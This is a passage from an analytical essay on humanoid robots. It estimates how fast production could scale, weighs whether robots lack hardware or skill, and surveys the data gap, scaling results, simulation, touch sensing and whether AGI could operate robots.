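Counting one robot as one worker is reasonable for now. Epoch AI finds that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people but could work 20 hours a day. Compared with a person who works 2,000 hours a year, one of these robots would do the work of 0.4 to 1.2 people. A robot that worked the same hours as fast as a person would do the work of more than three people.

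If production stays constant, the time needed is the number of robots divided by production per year. If production doubles every year, the time in years is

**t = log2(1 + 0.69 × robots needed ÷ starting production per year)**

The table ignores robots that already exist and assumes that none wear out.

| Starting production per year | 1%, constant production | 10%, constant production | 1%, doubling yearly | 10%, doubling yearly |
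|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (about the 2026 level) | 400 years | 4,000 years | 8.1 years | 11.4 years |
| 500,000 (present reducer ceiling) | 40 years | 400 years | 4.8 years | 8.1 years |
| 1.5 million | 13 years | 133 years | 3.4 years | 6.5 years |
| 3 million | 6.7 years | 67 years | 2.5 years | 5.6 years |
| 5 million | 4 years | 40 years | 1.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 10 million | 2 years | 20 years | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
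| 15 million | 1.3 years | 13 years | 0.9 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 billion (Todd) | 1 week | 10 weeks | 1 week | 10 weeks |

Denain and Rivière's production rates apply three years after demand surges, so the estimates here include those three years. If production starts at 1.5 to 10 million robots a year and then doubles every year, robots would equal 1 percent of manual workers about four to six years after the surge, and 10 percent after seven to nine and a half. If production doubled only every two years after 2030, reaching 10 percent would take 9 to 14 years, close to the 10 to 20 years guessed in the Asterisk debate.

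If robots wear out after three years, the number in service can't exceed three years' production. Constant production of 3 million a year would never provide more than 9 million robots, equal to less than 0.5 percent of the number of manual workers. Keeping 200 million in service would take about 67 million replacements a year.

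## Is skill, rather than hardware, what is missing?

Few employers are waiting for humanoids today. Most of the robots shipped in 2026 went to shows, research and data collection, so a shortage of gears or memory will matter much more once robots can do jobs that employers will pay for. A weak body, or poor control of a good one, could be holding them back.

### The teleoperation test

Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot at a distance, is a simple way to test whether a robot lacks skill or adequate hardware. If a person can do a job through the robot, the hardware is good enough and the robot lacks the skill. If even a skilled operator fails, the hardware is probably the problem.

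A commenter in the forum discussion *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?* made an early version of this argument, predicting that a cheap program able to operate existing remote-controlled robots as well as a person, given the same sensors and hours of practice, would lead to billions of robots within a few years. Another participant replied that people are cheaper than robots for many jobs. The test can't settle that objection because it measures what a robot's body can do, not what it costs.

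Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at an event in October 2024, but according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026), people were apparently controlling them. This suggests that the robots had the hardware to serve drinks but lacked the software to do it on their own.

Household tasks provide more detailed evidence. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 challenges for humanoids, such as peeling an orange and unlocking a door with a key. Physical Intelligence completed most of them within about three months. To teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, its staff operated the robot themselves and recorded 176 successful attempts, about eight hours of data. The trained robots succeeded 52 percent of the time across the challenges and usually took 4 to 10 times as long as a person. The operators had already done these tasks with the same hardware, so at least some of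 the failures came from poor control. The number that did depends on how often the operators also failed.

Hospital delivery robots are an older example. According to an investors' analysis in Colossus, the first, HelpMate, began paid work in 1991, and today's models have much the same shape. They have never become common, and the analysis attributes this to software that can't cope with blocked corridors and crowded lifts.

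Other failures come from the robot's body. Understanding AI describes a 2025 research system that let an operator control a whole humanoid, but the motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes, especially when the robot crouched. Unitree's G1 could once carry a box of a couple of kilograms for about five minutes before it had to stop for half an hour or more. It can now work for 5 to 15 minutes before stopping for 10. Some of Agility Robotics' robots fell over because of a fault that a better operator couldn't have fixed. A circuit board in their legs slowly bent until a cable came loose whenever they crouched.

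The test is less reliable for showing that a robot's body is inadequate than for showing that it is good enough. Holson points out that operators get no force feedback from the robot's wrists and hardly any sense of touch, and can do little with the fingers except open and close them. He guesses that they can place things to within 1 to 3 centimetres. An operator might therefore fail at a task that a program with direct access to the robot's sensors could do. Slowness is also hard to interpret, because either the controls or the motors could be the cause.

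Successful demonstrations can also mislead. Developers tend to choose tasks that suit their robots, and handling a towel requires neither strong wrists nor precise fingers. Most demonstrations last only minutes, which is too short to reveal that a hand wears out in a month.

### What robots can do on their own

Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) rates how well robots do 14 tasks without human control. It considers the best robot for each task, whatever its shape.

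| Rating | Handling objects | Getting around |
|---|---|---|
| In commercial production use | Picking varied warehouse items | Underwater inspection |
| In pilot use | None | Delivering food, carrying a person through a building |
| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom | None |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash | None |
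| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals | None |

Getting around is easier than handling objects because small errors rarely matter. A robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

Only one of the 11 handling tasks had reached regular commercial use. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks items as different as books and bags of sweets. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse robots succeed more than 99 percent of the time. Vulcan works in an area without people and signals for help when it can't handle an item. By comparison, a humanoid from the American company Figure sorted packages for an hour with about 95 percent accuracy, at roughly a quarter of a worker's speed.

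Robots already do simple versions of some household tasks for money. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial customers in three months, and 99 percent met the quality standard. Physical Intelligence reported 95 percent success on T-shirts and shorts but 75 percent on harder items such as jeans. Nobody had yet sold a service that folded the full mix of a household's clothes.

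Rivière and Denain consider the main bottleneck to be transfer, which means doing a task with new objects or in new places without much retraining. Physical Intelligence's robots have folded unfamiliar clothes and tidied rooms in homes that weren't in their training data, but most demonstrations show a robot tuned for one task in one setting.

This matters commercially because conventional machines already do most of the jobs that repeat often enough to justify months of preparation. The manual jobs that remain tend to vary. Understanding AI describes a Galbot robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse that needed five minutes of training for each new product. That is acceptable in a warehouse, but it would be a problem in plumbing, where workers meet unfamiliar pipes every day.

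Transfer to new tasks may be improving quickly. In August 2026 the robot software company Generalist announced that its latest model could do a new task after one human demonstration. Skild AI soon said its model could learn tasks up to ten minutes long from a single video. Both claims come from the companies themselves. Generalist's chief executive also said that a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip may still be unable to manage one with buckles.

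### Why more chips can't supply the experience

Language models learned from text that people had already written. A robot model needs video and the motor commands that produced each movement, and someone usually has to run a robot to collect this data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of data.

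A developer with more chips can train on the same recordings again, but each repetition teaches the model less. *Mind to Hand* (2025) finds that a formula from language models also fits robot training. Each repetition is worth less than the one before by a fraction of

**1 − e^(−1 ÷ R)**

where R measures how well the data stand up to repetition. If R were 10, each repetition would be worth about 10 percent less than the last, and even endless repetition would be worth only about ten and a half times a single pass.

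Companies are now collecting data faster. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that the data company Scale AI gathered more than 100,000 hours of robotics data in one year, or about 11 years of data. At that pace, collecting 100,000 years of data would still take almost 9,000 years.

But the pace depends on how many robots record data. The full gap is about 876 million hours. If each robot recorded 2,000 hours a year, about 440,000 robots could close it in one year. About 44,000 could close it in ten, which is slightly fewer than the number of humanoids the industry is expected to produce in 2026. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, operators would cost about $17.5 billion in total. That is a lot to spend on training data, but it means that closing the gap is limited more by money and the number of robots than by time.

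Goldberg would rather have robots do paid work while they collect data. He suggests using conventional engineering to make them reliable at a narrow job, then using the recordings to teach them related skills. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. But sorting packages teaches a robot little about kitchens, and some hours of data are more useful than others. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) cites a robot model that improved when its developers removed one of the training datasets.

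Goldberg's comparison also doesn't show how much data a capable robot needs. Robot models usually start from networks already trained on text and images, so they don't need robot data to learn what a teapot is.

### What more robot data achieves

AgiBot has run one of the largest tests. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) describes four versions of a robot model, trained on between 300 and 30,000 hours of recordings. The researchers tested each version on 100 tasks, such as pouring, stacking and folding, with ten attempts per task. The objects and surroundings were new to the robots, and the researchers did not train the model further for the tasks.

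| Training recordings | Success, main robot | Success, second robot |
|---|---|---|
| 300 hours | 17.1% | 13.4% |
| 1,200 hours | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| 5,000 hours | 27.3% | 23.5% |
| 30,000 hours | 44.1% | 31.1% |

The second robot supplied less than 2 percent of the recordings, so it must have benefited from data collected with other machines. Robot makers may therefore not have to start again with each new design. However, the small datasets are less effective than they appear here, because all four versions started from components already trained on tens of thousands of hours of video and robot movements.

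The robots did best at the skills they had practised most. With 824 hours of wiping in the data, the main robot succeeded in 77 percent of its wiping attempts. It succeeded in only 3 percent of its attempts at sweeping, a similar movement with 65 hours of data. Both robots failed in all 240 attempts with zips, for which the data included 16 hours of practice. Hardware also mattered. The main robot often dropped large cups when shaking them, while the second robot, which had a wider gripper, did better.

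These results give two very rough estimates of how much data the main robot would need for 99 percent success. Going from 5,000 to 30,000 hours multiplied its odds of success by 2.1. If the odds kept rising at that rate, 99 percent would take about 400,000 years of recordings. Comparing skills gives a much faster rate, with the odds rising about sevenfold for every tenfold increase in practice, so about 1,000 years would be enough. Goldberg's 100,000 years lies between the two estimates, though neither trend has to continue that far. A robot that trains for a particular job needs much less data.

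Precise work needs more data. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) tests this on inserting a peg, stacking blocks and rolling a ball to a target. The failure rate fell steadily as the amount of data grew, and the data needed for a given success rate followed this equation:

**log N = a + b ÷ (P − c)**

N is the amount of data, P is the error the task allows, and a, b and c are constants for the task. In a made-up example with a = 1, b = 2 and c = 0, a robot needs 100 examples if it can be off by 2 millimetres, 1,000 for 1 millimetre and 100,000 for half a millimetre. If real jobs follow the same pattern, robots could learn to move boxes long before they can assemble electronics.

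### Human video and simulation

Video of people at work is cheaper to collect than robot data because it requires only a camera. *EgoScale* (2026) trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video filmed from the worker's point of view. Models trained on 1,000 or 2,000 hours soon stopped improving or got worse, while those trained on 10,000 or more kept improving throughout training. Models that predicted human hand movements more accurately also performed better later on a real robot.

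*UniWAM* (2026) compares robot datasets of 250 to 5,000 hours with and without an equal amount of human video. The video helped only once there were about 1,000 hours of each, and its benefit grew with the dataset. Human video can therefore supplement a large robot dataset but not replace it.

Goldberg is more doubtful about ordinary internet video. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, but computers can't yet recover precise 3D finger movements from 2D video. First-person recordings made for training avoid part of this problem because the camera stays close to the hands.

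More chips provide more practice only in simulation. Columbia Engineering's *highly dexterous robot hand can operate in the dark* reports that a five-fingered hand completed about a year of simulated practice in hours. It learned to handle objects using only touch and the positions of its 15 joints. Goldberg says simulation works well for walking and flying but considers it unreliable for handling objects. Friction and tiny changes in shape are hard to model, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. The Columbia hand shows that simulation can teach some object handling, though turning an object in the fingers is only a small part of manual work.

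### Can robots become dexterous without touch?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that more video won't be enough to teach robots dexterity. AI learned to recognise speech and images, he writes, because engineers already knew how to record those signals and which parts of them mattered. Speech programs, for example, split sound into frequency bands using methods that came partly from telephone engineering. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch, so a video of a hand leaves out much of what the person uses to control it.

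Brooks supports this with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. Brooks also thinks people follow a plan and adjust it by touch, whereas most robots learn to react to whatever their sensors show at the moment. He expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

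The experiment is weaker support than it first appears, because the woman did light the match. She still had feeling in the rest of her hand and could sense the force in her muscles, so she had more feedback than a robot with only cameras. But her result suggests that poor touch can slow work without making it impossible. By the cost formula used earlier, a robot that works at a quarter of a person's speed costs four times as much per human-equivalent hour as one that matches a person's speed, which could be acceptable for some jobs.

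Holson, who worked closely with Brooks, had listed the lack of touch as a limit but has since changed some of his views. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he says he expected using a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing. Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone. A wrist camera shows the rubber fingertips bending and the knife pressing into the bread, and the model infers the force from those images. Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six.

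This is a good reply to the claim that robots can't learn such tasks from vision, but it doesn't show that vision will make them reliable. Success about half the time isn't enough for paid work. Holson himself says nobody knows whether cameras are enough, and a camera can't help a robot feel for keys in a pocket. He estimates that each step towards handling new objects and places takes about ten times as much data. In January 2026 he published harder challenges, including making a bed and hammering a nail. By September, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of them.

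If touch does prove necessary, progress in control will depend on better hardware. *Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026), a primer for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites analysts who name touch sensors, six-axis force sensors and roller screws as the only humanoid parts that industry can't yet mass-produce.

### Would AGI be able to use a robot?

If AGI can do nearly all human work, it can control a robot by definition. It is less clear whether an AI that has mastered remote work but hasn't yet learned to move a body could do so. Binder expects such an AI to operate machines well, and the main doubt is whether it can react fast enough.

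Tests by the AI developer Anthropic give some support to both sides. General-purpose AI models did far worse when they controlled robots directly than when they used a specialised robot model to turn camera images into movements. Newer models are better at supervising the robot model and noticing when a proposed movement will fail. Even the best supervisors made the robot model's overall performance slightly worse, but they helped on tasks it couldn't do alone. So far, general intelligence seems to improve a robot's judgement more readily than its manual skill.

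The strongest reason to side with Binder is how little practice people need. By age 18, a person has been awake for roughly 105,000 hours, about as much time as Scale AI says it recorded in one year. A thousand robots running day and night could log that much in less than five days. The need for 100,000 years of data comes from today's training methods, so if AGI learned from experience as efficiently as people do, the data gap would close almost at once.

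The comparison makes the robot's task look easier than it is, because people start with brains that evolution has shaped for movement and they feel everything they touch. Some practice, like the chef's soufflés, also has to happen one attempt at a time. An AI that could do a researcher's work might find better training methods and build better simulators, but it would still have to check them on real objects. That seems likely to cause a delay of months or a few years, if the robots have adequate sensors.

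### Whether parts run short before or after robots become skilful

If robots mainly lack good control, parts and chips aren't limiting their work today. The worst shortages would then come after a breakthrough in control, because new software could spread far faster than factories could build humanoids. Robot arms might benefit first, since factories already buy them in large numbers.

Slower improvement in control would give suppliers time to prepare. AgiBot's robots improved unevenly, making much more progress on wiping than on sweeping and none on zips. If that pattern continues, each new skill will bring another group of customers, and gear makers can expand as orders arrive. If learning from one demonstration works as well as Generalist and Skild AI claim, a sudden surge in demand would be much more likely.

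Poor hardware can also slow the learning of skills, because a robot that overheats or breaks its fingers collects less practice data. Tesla seems to have problems with both hardware and skill, since the hands of its Optimus robots remain unreliable and most of the robots are still in testing and training.
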